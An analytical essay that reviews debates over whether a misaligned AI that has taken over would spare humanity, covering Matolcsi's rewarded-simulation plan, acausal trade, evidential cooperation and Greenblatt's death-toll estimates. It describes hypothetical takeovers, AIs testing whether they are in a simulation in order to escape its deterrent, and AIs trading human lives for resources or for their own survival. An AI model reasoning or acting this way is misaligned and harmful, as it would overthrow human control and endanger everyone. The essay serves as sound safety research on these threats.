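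Even kind aliens might have better uses for their resources. With 20 galaxies they could support an enormous number of new happy beings, without giving anything to an AI that had destroyed its makers. Aliens who only wanted to maximize happiness would probably do that. Kind aliens would trade for us only if they thought that people who had already lived had a special claim on their help, or if the AI would accept very little in return. Many humans would feel such a claim if they came across the stored minds of a murdered species, but that is weak evidence that aliens would.

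The aliens might also care about humanity without caring about each human. Aliens who wanted humans for a museum or a zoo would need only a small population, so an AI that expected to sell to them could save a few thousand people and let the rest die. An AI that only wanted payment would also sell humans to cruel buyers if they offered more.

Kind aliens might want to pay more for people whom the AI had left alive and free on Earth, much as Matolcsi proposes larger rewards for AIs that behave better. That would give an AI a reason to spare everyone, but only if it already expected such an offer when it took over. Once the AI has scanned people, it has no other use for the scans, so buyers can get them for almost nothing. An AI that foresees this may not bother to make the scans. The aliens would do better to promise a good price in advance, but the AI has to decide what to do with people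 millions of years before it meets anyone who could make that promise.

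## Simulations and bargains without contact

An AI might expect a reward for sparing people even if it never met anyone who could provide one. It could suspect that its world was a simulation and that the simulators were watching how it treated the humans inside. Or it could expect a reward from a civilisation it could never contact, if each could work out what the other would do.

### From anthropic capture to a concrete plan

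Rolf Nelson's 2007 suggestion and Bostrom's passage on anthropic capture in *Superintelligence* both rely on simulations. Anthropic reasoning means working out where you probably are from what you observe. If a thousand simulated AIs and one real AI all see the same things, each should think it is probably in a simulation. The real one then has the same reason as the others to do what the simulators reward. The AI only has to think it likely enough that someone, somewhere, is running such a simulation, so nobody has to run one today.

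Matolcsi had heard parts of this idea from various people but could not find it written up as a concrete plan. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* describes a plan that humans could carry out if they build a superintelligence that shares their goals and go on to settle much of the universe.

These successful humans would use a small part of their resources to simulate many civilisations on the verge of building advanced AI. The simulations would have to fool an AI that was just smart enough to take over its world and had not yet had time to build far smarter successors. Matolcsi expects computer simulations to be good enough. If they weren't, the humans could use real planets, where life would evolve and build AI under fake stars while tiny robots watched.

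When an AI took over one of these worlds, the simulators would watch what it did next. To pass, it would have to leave the humans alone and rewrite its own code so that neither it nor its successors would ever harm them. After checking that the rewrite had worked, the simulators would reveal themselves and give the AI ten planets in the real universe, to use as it liked as long as it didn't torture anyone. If the AI harmed the humans, or began testing whether it was in a simulation before rewriting its code, the simulators would stop it and give it at most a server to run on.

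An AI that took over the real Earth would face the same choice without knowing that its world was real. It could read that humans had planned such simulations, and Matolcsi says he published his post mainly to give future AIs that evidence. If the AI committed to the bargain and then found no simulators, humans would keep Earth and the AI would have everything else.

### When an AI should accept

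Suppose the AI wants as many planets as possible and thinks the probability that it is in a simulation is p. Sparing people gains it 10 planets if it is in a simulation and loses it 1 planet if it isn't. If a server is worth nothing to it, it should spare them when

10 × p > 1 × (1 − p), or p > 1/11.

A probability of a little over 9% is therefore enough. To see where p might come from, let q be the fraction of civilisations like ours that build an AI with the right goals, and suppose each of those that succeed runs N simulations in which an AI takes over. There are then qN/(1 − q) simulated takeovers for every real one. If 1% of civilisations succeed and each runs 1,000 simulations, about 10 out of 11 AIs in this position are in simulations.

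Putting these quantities into the rule gives 10N × q > 1 − q. Since 10N is the total number of planets that each successful civilisation gives away, an AI with linear values should respond the same way to a million simulations with a prize of 10 planets as to one simulation with a prize of 10 million. Matolcsi agrees, but he would still run many simulations because the first AI to take over might not reason so consistently, and a high probability of being in a simulation might impress it more than a small chance of an enormous prize. He also expects the simulations to use far fewer resources than the prizes.

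Ten planets would be far too small a reward if sparing people delayed the AI's expansion. By Ord's estimate, about 10,000 stars go out of reach every second, so ten planets might make up for only a ten-thousandth of a second of delay.

The rule is easy to restate for delay. Let c be the share of its universe that the AI loses by sparing people, and y the total share that each successful civilisation pays to AIs that spare them. If the universes are the same size, the AI should accept when

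q × y > (1 − q) × c.

Matolcsi thinks the people who care most about their friends and families could easily raise one part in ten million of humanity's future resources. If people alive today ended up with equal shares of the universe, 800 of them would own that much. If y is that large, the AI should accept a one-month delay when more than about one civilisation in 6,000 succeeds, and a one-year delay when more than one in 500 does. If aliens are expanding towards us, a year's delay could lose the AI up to one part in 100 million, and at that maximum the threshold is 1/11 again.

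The AI also has to allow for the possibility that successful humans wouldn't keep to the plan. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that they would, they have to offer twice as much. They can still do this as long as q isn't tiny.

### Binding itself before it knows

An AI that could find out whether it was in a simulation would spare the people inside one, collect its planets, and kill people outside. The successful humans would then be rewarding good behaviour that saved nobody. Under the plan, testing therefore counts as a failure. An AI that tests first gets only a server if it is in a simulation and the whole universe if it isn't, the same as if it had killed everyone straight away.

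The AI could test whether it is in a simulation by building very smart successors, beginning large-scale space colonisation that the simulators would have to simulate, or running computations meant to strain their computers. Once it has bound itself by changing its code, it can do all of these. As it spreads through the galaxy, it will grow more confident that its world is real, because simulators would be unlikely to build one so large. By then its new code will stop it from harming anyone on Earth.

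To bind itself reliably, the AI would have to solve much of the alignment problem for its own successors, without first making itself smart enough to learn whether it was in a simulation. Matolcsi would let it take as long as it needed, but it might need a smarter assistant to solve the problem, and building one might count as testing for a simulation. An AI racing against a rival may not have the time. Greenblatt, who agreed with most of Matolcsi's argument, added in the comments that the AI would have to make its largest sacrifices during and soon after the takeover, when it would still be poor at predicting what distant civilisations will do.

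Soares's 2022 post had already argued that humans with today's computers could not fool a superintelligence about where it was. Matolcsi accepts this but doesn't think it applies to a civilisation that has settled many galaxies, which could alter the AI's sensor readings and even its thinking. The AI also couldn't know what kinds of computer existed outside its world, or whether the laws of physics were the same there.

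A commenter made the subtler objection that an AI might judge itself real even if its world looked exactly like a simulation, because simpler explanations deserve more weight. "I am in a simulation" seems to require everything that "I am on Earth" requires, plus a description of which simulation. Matolcsi replied that both explanations have to specify one place in a huge universe, and that specifying a computer on a distant planet takes no more information than specifying Earth. His reply is reasonable, but there is no agreed theory of how a mind much smaller than the universe should weigh such explanations.

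### Acausal trade and decision theory

Matolcsi thinks his plan is essentially acausal trade, a bargain between parties who cannot communicate, in which each acts on its reasoning about what the other would do. Greenblatt described the trade using two equally large universes, one controlled by humans and the other by a misaligned AI. The AI gives up less than one part in 100 million of its universe to keep the humans there alive, and the humans in the other universe use one part in a million of theirs for the AI's goals. Both sides gain by their own standards.

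Neither side can wait to see whether the other has kept its part of the bargain. The humans have to predict whether the AI will spare people, perhaps by studying minds like it, and keep their part only if they predict that it will. The AI has to predict that the humans will do this. The humans could make their prediction by simulating the AI in detail, but any accurate method would work.

Whether an AI would take part depends on its decision theory, its rule for choosing between actions. An AI that follows causal decision theory chooses the action with the best expected effects. It has no reason to trade with humans in a universe it cannot reach, because nothing it does on Earth can affect them. It may still spare people if it thinks it could be in a simulation, because in a simulation sparing them would cause the simulators to reward it. An AI that follows evidential decision theory chooses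 the action that would be the best news about the world. Sparing people is good news if it means that humans elsewhere have probably predicted this and kept their side of the trade. An AI that follows updateless decision theory acts on the policy it would have chosen before it learned which situation it was in. Before it knew whether it would control a universe or depend on those who did, it would have chosen to trade.

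In Parfit's hitchhiker, a standard example in decision theory, a driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her when they get there. A causal reasoner would keep the money once in town, because paying could no longer save his life. The driver can foresee this, so she leaves a causal reasoner in the desert. Soares says he would pay, because when he imagines not paying, he imagines having died in the desert. Another commenter objected that someone who cares only about the actual world, and already knows that he has reached town, is better off keeping the money.

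The successful humans would be in the hitchhiker's position, because they would already be safe by the time they had to keep their side of the bargain. The simulation plan can therefore work on an AI that follows causal decision theory, but the humans need a reason other than their own safety to keep the bargain, such as a promise, a different decision theory or concern for people elsewhere.

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) has fewer requirements than a trade. Suppose you have to choose between keeping $1 and giving a stranger $10, and the stranger, who thinks almost exactly as you do, has the same choice. If you give, that is strong evidence that the stranger will give too. You don't have to make an offer or predict this particular stranger, and nobody has to reward you. ECL applies the same reasoning to a universe so large that it contains many agents who think alike but want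 different things.

A misaligned AI might spare people because some similar agents would want it to, and because deciding to help others would make it more likely, in its view, that similar agents will help it. Let r be that increase in probability. If their help would be worth b to the AI and helping them would leave it worse off by c, it should cooperate when r × b > c. For example, if c is a billionth of a universe and b is a millionth, r has to be more than one in a thousand. The AI would have to believe that its thinking resembled theirs closely enough to meet this threshold, and that sparing people was one of the more useful things it could do for them.

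| | What the AI has to believe | Need for a prediction of this AI | Can it move a causal reasoner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded simulation | It may be in the simulation | None, since the simulators watch it act | Yes |
| Acausal trade | A distant party pays only if it predicts that the AI will cooperate | Yes | No |
| ECL | Its choice is evidence about what similar agents choose | None | No |

Matolcsi prefers to talk about simulations because he finds it easy to get confused about acausal trade, and because the first AI to take over might be a causal reasoner. Greenblatt doubts that simulations would save people from such an AI. Others could also run simulations, with different demands, and he thinks these others would probably get the AI to give up everything it owned. People would then have to bargain with whoever had exploited the AI.

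### Whether enough civilisations succeed

A civilisation can keep its side of a bargain only if it survives, and Soares thinks the survivors might be too rare. His objection uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in a separate branch of reality, weighted by its probability. If humans ended up in control in 20% of the branches that start from today, by weight, they would easily have enough resources to save the humans in the other branches.

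Soares points out that being 20% confident of success is different from expecting 20% of branches to succeed. Someone who hasn't checked whether 391 is prime might be 50% sure that it is, but 391 is 17 × 23 in every branch. The difficulty of alignment could be similarly fixed. If humanity is nowhere near able to solve it, almost every branch that starts from today will fail, and only a long run of lucky accidents could change the result.

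Soares gave the example of a world that would survive only if 75 quantum events, each with even odds, all turned out favorably. The surviving branches would have 2⁻⁷⁵ of the total weight, or about 3 × 10⁻²³. The reachable universe has between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, so even if the survivors gave away everything they had, they could offer only between a fortieth of a star and three stars for each lost world. He later explained that he chose 75 because it was roughly the point at which survivors could no longer offer one star, and that it wasn't an estimate of humanity's chances.

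Matolcsi answered that the survivors could come from branches that split off 200 years ago, not just from those that start today. They could also come from any civilisation similar enough to ours that his making this proposal is evidence that someone there would make a similar one. The proposal only needs people who don't yet know whether they will succeed. The successful civilisations could also make up for low odds by running more simulations and offering more.

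Soares agreed that going back further helps. He thought 75 quantum events would very likely be enough if they could start 50 years ago, since different people would be born. But more distant survivors would have more lost worlds to save and less attachment to the people in any one of them. Someone who waited until the AI's factories were approaching could not count on other versions of themselves to bargain for their survival, because nearly all of those versions would be dying too.

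Matolcsi and Greenblatt also used Soares's own career to argue that 2⁻⁷⁵ is far too low. Which child a couple conceives depends on tiny chance events, so a few quantum events 35 years ago could have decided whether someone like Soares was born. If his work lowers the chance of a takeover by even one in 10 billion, those few events could make at least that much difference. Greenblatt applied the argument to the past ten years, suggesting that about ten quantum events might be enough to spare Soares a week's illness, and that an extra week of his work would lower the risk by about one in 10 trillion. Soares replied that his best guess was still that saving a doomed world from where it stands now would take more than 75 events, but that he hadn't thought about it in detail and was open to argument.

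Their argument seems right, but it sets only a very low minimum. If one branch in 10 billion succeeded, each successful branch would have to give up about a sixth of its universe to make up for a one-month delay, and twice its universe for a one-year delay. Greenblatt accepted that odds like these would make trade difficult.

He preferred a wider arrangement that resembles insurance. In an example with three planets, the inhabitants of each have an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI. They agree that any planet that keeps control will use up to a thousandth of its resources to pay the AIs on the others to spare people. Everyone then survives unless all three planets fail, so each planet's risk of extinction falls from 1/2 to 1/8. Greenblatt guessed that evolved species might control 1% of everything and be willing to pay a millionth of that to save others. That would be one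 part in 100 million of everything, about 50 times the share lost to a one-year delay at Ord's rate.

Soares replied that nobody wants to share health insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a throat tumour. Competent civilisations would notice their competence and leave the insurance pool, and the rest might all fail for the same reason. Greenblatt answered that everyone would have wanted to join at age ten, before anyone smoked, and that an updateless reasoner would still honour that agreement after learning it was healthy. He also thought it very unlikely that more than 99.9% of civilisations that look about as competent as ours would fail. If the remaining 0.1% each contributed a thousandth of their resources, every failed civilisation could offer its AI about a millionth of a universe.

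The insurance argument makes 2⁻⁷⁵ much less relevant, but it works only if species we know nothing about agree to a contract that the successful ones would be better off breaking. Soares compared it to an offer that becomes void if you read the small print.

### Which AI the survivors should pay

Soares next objected that survivors wouldn't know what to offer the AI. One misaligned AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and the survivors would have trouble working out which one had taken over in a branch they could not see.

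This isn't a problem in a simulation, because the simulators can see what the AI wants. For acausal trade, Matolcsi suggests choosing AIs at random from those that humans might have built. A commenter calculated that if describing an AI's goals took 100 bits, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ possible AIs, or about 10³⁰, far too many to compensate. Matolcsi replied that each civilisation could compensate just one, chosen by a quantum lottery, so that every AI would be compensated in 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the successful branches. Each AI also takes over in only about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the failed branches, so both sides of the rule shrink by the same factor and the AI should accept under the same conditions as before.

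Soares then argued that the lottery would mostly choose AIs that had never existed. He compared the problem to a box of gas that was once squeezed into one corner and has since spread out. Almost none of the plausible arrangements of molecules that someone might invent could have come from gas that started in the corner. Similarly, if survivors imagined plausible dead civilisations, nearly all of their payments would go to AIs that nobody had built. Each extra bit of uncertainty would halve the amount that reached real AIs. He thought 50 bits would be a generous guess and 1,000 was quite possible.

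Matolcsi asked him to imagine a universe with only two AIs, one real and one simulated, which wanted different things and lived in very different worlds. Each learned that giving up a planet would earn the simulated AI ten planets and the real one nothing. As long as neither could tell which it was, both should give up the planet, even though the simulated AI was nothing like the real one.

Matolcsi and Soares could not agree, so Matolcsi offered to bet $100 on what a panel of judges would decide. Soares changed his mind while they were settling the exact question for the judges, and the bet never went ahead. He accepted that his argument about imagined civilisations was wrong and that misaligned AIs should take the simulators' offers, provided the simulations were convincing enough that the AIs could not tell them from reality. He still thought it might be very hard to fool a superintelligence.

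He also conceded that simulators could find real examples by watching for a nearby alien species about to launch a misaligned AI. They could stay hidden, let the AI take over, and reward it if it spared its makers. But he said they might as well introduce themselves and buy the makers from the AI. He therefore still expected that people's best hope of rescue after a takeover was a sale to aliens the AI would actually meet, though he no longer thought that only a vanishingly small share of those aliens would be acting on a bargain. Matolcsi would still run simulations, because they could protect people even if an AI found no friendly aliens within reach.

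### Whether the winners would choose to pay

People who had survived and settled the universe might have better uses for their planets than saving an Earth. Soares guesses that one big universe is more than twice as much fun as two small ones, because people can do more together. Matolcsi responds that many people already think giving up a few distant planets to save an Earth is obviously worthwhile. A small group of them could do so with their own resources and without anyone else's agreement, unless minorities in that future were unable to act on their values.

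He was also annoyed that Soares raised this objection at all. He argued that someone who warns parents that AI will probably kill their children, and who thinks a billionth of humanity's future resources could prevent it, should admit that they would rather spend those resources on something else.

Oliver Habryka thought a civilisation that cared about doomed people might do better to build new Earths and let those people live there, which seemed to him a lot easier than paying an AI elsewhere. Anyone who cared whether the original people survived would find this a poor substitute, but successful humans might come to see little difference.

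Matolcsi wanted to commit himself now because he feared his future self would no longer feel the danger. After a million safe years, giving ten planets for someone else's Earth might seem a bad bargain. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research advised him to promise only to think carefully about the plan later, because acausal trade could also expose people to threats. Another commenter doubted that a promise made today could bind anyone in the distant future, and compared such a promise to a child's vow to spend all their money on comic books as an adult. Matolcsi thought a rich adult would probably honour a solemn childhood promise to spend one hundred-millionth of their money on toys.

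After reading the comments, he softened the promise. If humanity succeeds and he is alive to see it, he will argue for the plan and put a significant fraction of his own resources into it, unless someone finds a serious reason not to. One person's promise is weak evidence about what a civilisation would do, but the plan needs only about 800 people's shares.

### Simulators with other interests

An AI that suspects it is in a simulation still has to guess what the simulators want. Soares sees no particular reason for it to expect a reward for kindness to humans, since simulators might as easily care about gold obelisks. Matolcsi thinks that anyone who simulated Earth just before the arrival of superintelligence would probably be descended from Earth, either humans or a misaligned AI, and that humans are at least as likely as AIs to want such simulations. He finds it unlikely that many other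 explanations would seem equally plausible to an AI, but he counts this as a way the plan could fail.

A commenter pointed out that a misaligned AI could use the same strategy. After taking over, it could run huge numbers of low-compute simulations in which nobody rewarded kindness, so that its earlier self would think it was probably in one of them and could safely kill everyone. A paperclip maximizer could even reward simulated AIs for making paperclips. Matolcsi replied that the rewards matter more than the number of simulations, and that few others would want to offer more for Earth than humans would. Some humans would give up a galaxy in one universe to save Earth in another, but an AI with linear values would lose by giving up more planets than it got back.

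Civilisations descended from other species could also bargain with an AI. One commenter imagined that the ancient relatives of crocodiles had a 20% chance, from the Triassic onwards, of evolving into a civilisation that built a friendly AI. Such civilisations would control far more branches than humans do, and an AI might care more about pleasing them. Matolcsi doubted that they would be interested in us. He argued that humans who lived through a dangerous period will remember fearing for their families, whereas no crow 50 million years ago hoped that victorious primates would be kind to it. This is a reason to expect humans in particular to bargain for humans, but it doesn't rule out other civilisations bargaining for something different.

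### AIs that would refuse

Matolcsi considers an AI that ignores a good offer because it won't give up a planet in front of it for a reward from simulators it has never seen. He doubts that such an AI could manage a complicated takeover, but admits that plenty of shrewd politicians would dismiss the simulation argument too. A commenter worries instead that an AI that accepted arguments like this one might accept any story about invisible benefactors, and that others would exploit it before it could take over. Greenblatt replies that the plan doesn't depend on the AI being gullible, because it offers a trade that leaves the AI with more resources on average.

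Other AIs might want things that humans would refuse to provide. Matolcsi would happily give planets to an AI that wanted to fill them with rats on heroin, but not to one that wanted to torture people. He would look for a compromise. For example, an AI that loved hunting foxes might accept 30 planets stocked with robot foxes that felt nothing, instead of 10 with real ones. If no compromise existed, the AI would have no reason to cooperate, even if it believed it was in a simulation.

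The plan would also do little to reduce deaths during the takeover, because an AI would give up a few of its ten planets for a better chance of taking over the universe. Matolcsi says the AI probably wouldn't bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but might bomb the United States if that brought it closer to power.

### Offers, threats and simulated minds

An offer makes someone better off for cooperating than if you had left them alone, while a threat makes them worse off if they refuse. Soares expects a superintelligence to ignore threats, because an agent that reliably does so gives others no reason to make them. Matolcsi agrees that it may, and he also objects to threats on moral grounds. He thinks an AI that failed his test would usually be glad that the simulators had created it, because it would still get a server to run on.

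Whether simulating an AI threatens it depends on what the AI values. A paperclip maximizer loses nothing when someone simulates it, but another AI might care about the average experience of all its copies. If it ruled the real universe and had everything it wanted, a million new copies living on modest servers would lower that average. Soares calls Matolcsi's plan a threat to an AI like this, and Greenblatt agrees that it could be one.

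The difficulty is greater in a bolder version of the plan, which is meant for AIs that only want to survive. Matolcsi would guarantee the survival of a simulated AI that handed its world to a successor with human goals. An AI that only spared Earth would have a 50% chance of survival, and one that refused to cooperate at all would have at most 25%. Suppose an AI outside a simulation had a 99% chance of surviving if it kept power and a 95% chance if it handed power to a successor that promised to protect it. It should hand over power if it thinks it is more than about 7% likely to be in a simulation. But creating copies of an AI and switching most of them off when they refuse is very close to making a threat. Greenblatt expected that others would make competing demands on any AI that could be influenced this way, so it would take more to secure its cooperation. Matolcsi came to think that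 this version was less likely to work.

Even the modest version would create worlds of minds that might suffer. Matolcsi's rule is that everyone the simulators create should eventually be glad to have existed. He would prefer the simulated humans to be actors from outside the simulation, or imitations with no experiences. If an AI could detect the substitution, he would simulate real people and give them an afterlife good enough that even those who had suffered badly would be grateful for their lives.

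The simulators couldn't make an exception for the AI by simulating only AIs without feelings, because an AI with feelings would then know it was in the real world and could safely kill everyone. The rule that everyone should be glad to exist creates a similar problem. A permanently miserable AI could conclude that no decent simulator would have made it, and that nobody was going to reward it for sparing people. Matolcsi would accept this gap in the plan rather than create miserable minds to close it. Greenblatt pointed out that the successful humans might avoid the problem by predicting what AIs would do without simulating them. Matolcsi isn't sure that anyone could accurately predict such a complex mind without creating something that has experiences.

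## How likely sparing is

Researchers who estimate how many people a misaligned AI would kill usually assume that it has already taken over, so their figures don't include the chance of a takeover. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of a takeover, and expects one to kill half of humanity, puts an average person's chance of dying that way at 10%. Greenblatt, Christiano and Soares all give figures that assume a takeover, while most surveys ask about the overall risk.

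### Greenblatt's estimate

The most detailed estimate is in Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research. He begins with deaths from the AI's industrial growth. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cared about them or because someone would reward it for doing so. He then gives a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, for example because the AI was impatient or racing a rival. That leaves people a 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%, chance of surviving the growth, which he rounds to 70%.

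He thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance that the motive is strong enough that the AI would give up more than a thousandth of its resources. A motive that strong would usually outweigh impatience or rivalry, which lowers the 20% to about 15% and raises the chance of survival to 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%. Some AIs might also not want to grow quickly, which raises it slightly more, so he ends up with a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of humanity.

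He puts the chance that industry kills everyone at 15%. He doesn't explain this number, but it equals the chance that the AI has no motive to spare anyone, and he thinks growth would then kill everyone by default. In the remaining 10% of cases, the AI would presumably have some motive but not enough, and some people would survive the growth.

Greenblatt adds a 4% chance of extinction from AIs that want to kill or remake people, and a 5% chance from the takeover itself.

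| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Average share of people who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% | 15% | About 30% |
| Goals that require killing or remaking people | 8% | 4% | No estimate |
| The takeover, including failed attempts | No estimate | 5% | About 25% |
| All causes | No estimate | About 25% | About 50% |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%. Multiplying the chances of escaping each cause instead gives a 78% chance of survival (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95), or a 22% chance of extinction. The estimates are too rough for this difference to matter.

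Greenblatt guesses that about 35% of people die on average in the cases where humanity survives. With a 25% chance of extinction, the expected share of people killed is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or 51%. His other figures roughly support the 35%. They imply that, in the cases without extinction, industry kills about 16% of people on average and the takeover about 21%. If hostile goals kill another 3%, then 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97, or 64%, survive and 36% die.

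His average of half covers very different outcomes and doesn't mean he expects a typical takeover to kill half of humanity. He thinks the takeover itself, for instance, could kill most people or almost nobody.

### What counts as death

Greenblatt's totals also depend on his definitions, which count uploaded people as alive if they consented to being uploaded or would accept it on reflection. Everyone could therefore count as having survived even if no living human bodies remained.

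He agreed with a commenter that people whose scans are stored but never run count as dead. But he expects that an AI with any motive to run uploads would do so, because running a few would take very little of its resources.

Another commenter objected that an AI with a slight motive to spare people would be more likely to upload them than to preserve their bodies. It might do so without asking, confident that they would approve after thinking about it for a month. The commenter thought most people today would regard this as closer to death than survival. Greenblatt replied that counting such uploads as deaths wouldn't change his numbers much, since an AI that wanted to respect people's wishes could keep their bodies alive with only slightly more resources.

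This reply assumes that the AI wants to respect people's wishes. If the AI only wanted human minds to exist, or expected to sell them, it would have little reason to preserve bodies. If half the survivors in Greenblatt's estimate were people the AI had uploaded without asking, counting them as dead would raise the average death toll from half of humanity to three-quarters.

### Where the inputs come from

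No AI has ever taken over, so Greenblatt could not get any of these probabilities by counting past cases. He relies partly on physics and astronomy, which show roughly how much an AI would lose by waiting a month, and partly on the history of coups, which provides a loose comparison for deaths during a takeover. The 85% has the least support, and Greenblatt says he ran out of time to discuss the reasons for it in detail.

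One reader said they never knew how seriously to take percentages like these, and doubted that anyone knows enough to choose a number. The percentages still help show where people disagree. For example, two people can agree that sparing humanity would take almost none of an AI's resources but reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about whether the AI would have any motive to do it.

### Changing the inputs

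Let m be the probability that the AI has some motive to spare people. Suppose, as Greenblatt's figures suggest, that industrial growth kills everyone if there is no motive and leaves at least some people alive if there is one. With his figures for the other two causes, the chance of extinction is

1 − m × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 1 − 0.91m.

Lowering m by ten percentage points therefore raises the chance of extinction by about nine.

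A reader on Redwood Research's blog found most of Greenblatt's reasoning sensible but couldn't put m above 10–15%. The reader gave about 1% to care that the AI acquired in training, 1% to bargains with humans in other branches of reality, and 5–10% to bargains with aliens, whether acausal or made after meeting them. With m at 10–15%, the chance of extinction rises from 22% to 86–91%. The reader's figures add up to only 7–12%, which would put the chance of extinction at 89–94%. On average, more than 90% of people would then die.

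The reader's 1% for trained-in care depends on how alignment usually fails. The reader argued that developers who managed to give an AI a lasting concern for real people would probably have aligned it well enough to prevent a takeover. If an AI that took over did have some concern for people among its goals, the reader expected something like crude simulated humans constantly praising the AI. The reader gave this a 99% chance but admitted that the number was made up. Greenblatt mainly disagrees with the first point, since he thinks a slight concern could appear by accident.

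Greenblatt later split his estimate into parts in the comments. He gave a 35% chance that an AI would care enough to use more than one ten-billionth of its resources to keep humans alive. In another reply, he put the chance of slight kindness at roughly 50%. He gave a 75% chance that trade would provide enough reward for sparing humans, as long as the AI cared about acausal trade and no one offered it more to do something else.

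If the two reasons are independent, the chance that at least one applies is 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84%, almost exactly his original figure. But this assumes that both of his conditions for trade are certain to hold. If there were only a 70% chance that both held, the chance that trade would provide enough reward would be about 53%, and the combined chance would fall to 69%. Another commenter thought nobody should put trade above 50% or kindness above 25%, and believed both figures were much lower. Those limits would make the combined chance at most 63%.

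| Assumption about the AI's motive | Chance of some motive (m) | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's original figure | 85% | 22% |
| His later figures for care and trade, treated as independent | 84% | 24% |
| The same, with a 70% chance that his conditions for trade hold | 69% | 37% |
| 25% for care and 50% for trade | 63% | 43% |
| The sceptical reader's overall figure | 10–15% | 86–91% |
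| The sceptical reader's separate figures, added up | 7–12% | 89–94% |

Greenblatt also became somewhat more pessimistic after writing the notes. He raised the chance that industry kills more than half of humanity to about 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. He said much of the change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction. If the 25% also refers only to industry, his total for extinction rises to about a third.

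The 5% for the takeover matters less unless it is badly wrong. Doubling it raises the chance of extinction from 22% to about 27%. But the commenter who thought an AI would release an engineered virus as soon as it had enough robots would presumably choose a far higher figure. At 50%, the chance of extinction would be about 59%, even if m stayed at 85%. Anyone who thinks extinction is unlikely has to believe both that AIs usually have some reason to spare people and that they seldom gain much by killing everyone during the takeover.

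### Inputs that depend on each other

Multiplying these probabilities treats them as independent, but the AIs that take over may differ from misaligned AIs in general. AIs with modest goals or little patience have less reason to attempt a takeover, and an AI that cared a lot about people might not want to seize power from them. So the AIs that end up in control could be mostly patient and ambitious.

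Patience would make them more likely to spare people, but ambition could have the opposite effect if it came with linear values.

Suppose that 85% of misaligned AIs have some motive to spare people, but that these AIs take over only half as often as the rest. Among the AIs that take over, the share with such a motive would be 0.425/(0.425 + 0.15), or 74%, and the chance of extinction would be about 33%. Greenblatt's 85% is meant to describe AIs that have already taken over, so he may have allowed for this, but the only such effect he discusses is impatience. The effect also weakens the case for kindness more than the case for trade, because an AI that wants as many galaxies as it can get has a strong reason to accept galaxies in exchange for sparing people.

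The reasons for sparing people also share assumptions. A commenter suggested to Greenblatt that his optimism about AIs caring and his optimism about others trading for human survival both came from thinking that niceness is common among minds. He agreed they were correlated, and said he would become more pessimistic about both if he learned that humans, after enough reflection, wouldn't care at all about rescuing other humans.

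Suppose niceness is equally likely to be common or rare. If it is common, AIs care enough 60% of the time and trade works 95% of the time. If it is rare, the figures are 10% and 55%. The averages are still Greenblatt's 35% and 75%. But at least one reason applies 98% of the time if niceness is common and about 60% if it is rare, which averages 79% instead of 84%.

The average chance of extinction rises by only about four percentage points, to 28%, but the chance is about 11% if niceness is common and 46% if it is rare. The average doesn't show how much the estimate depends on how common niceness is among minds in general, which nobody knows.

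### Other people's estimates

Christiano and Greenblatt both give figures of about 50%, but for different things. Greenblatt expects half of living people to die on average, while Christiano gives a 50% chance that a takeover kills billions. Two billion deaths, a quarter of humanity, would count as billions, so Christiano's figure is compatible with an average loss of only about an eighth of humanity, or with a much larger one.

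Christiano has since become more worried about losing control of AI soon. Chivers (2026) quotes him in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." His statement is about whether AIs take over, so it doesn't change his estimate of what would happen to people afterwards.

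Soares expects a takeover to kill people rather than spare them or change them beyond recognition, but he has not tried hard to estimate the probability. In his exchange with Christiano, he was "not sure" whether he would put it above 90%, even leaving aside the possibility of a sale to aliens. He has also said he isn't arguing with high confidence against humanity getting a small future in an alien zoo, on an asteroid turned into a computer, or perhaps around a star. But he thinks an AI is unlikely to leave humanity confined to the solar system with primitive technology.

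*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is more confident. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Yudkowsky refuses to give a percentage and summarises the book's argument by its title: if companies build superhuman AI with present methods, everyone dies. Being 99% sure of extinction with Greenblatt's other figures would require setting m at about 1%.

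Matolcsi argues against putting the chance of extinction above 80%, which corresponds to an m of about 22% with the same figures. Anyone more pessimistic has to be fairly sure that kindness, trade with aliens and rewards from simulators would all fail to make the AI spare humanity, or expect far more deaths in the takeover itself.

John Clark Levin, who writes about AI on LessWrong, replied to Greenblatt in 2026. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, with little chance of anything in between. He argues that if people saw that the oceans were going to boil, they would fight back desperately, and would either defeat the AI before it had a decisive advantage or give it a reason to exterminate them. Armies, hospitals and power grids can keep deaths low for a while, but once something overwhelms them, deaths rise quickly. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody,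 but he says roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

The comparison with airliners is weak because passengers all go through the same crash, while people are spread across a planet and a disaster can reach some much later than others. The argument about resistance is better, since it is hard to imagine people standing by while industry slowly ruins their world. But Greenblatt is mostly considering growth after the AI already has effectively all power, when resistance may no longer make a difference.

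If Levin is right that middling death tolls are unlikely, extinction could be more likely than Greenblatt thinks, even if the average number of deaths stays the same. For example, if half of humanity died on average, but either everyone or no one died in each case, the chance of extinction would be 50%, twice Greenblatt's figure.

Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh human lives against galaxies. When today's systems defy people, he says, they have usually slipped into a hallucinating, psychotic or deliberately malicious persona. This seriously challenges any argument that relies on how little an AI would lose by sparing people, since an irrational AI might kill them even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests. But a very irrational AI would be less likely to take over.

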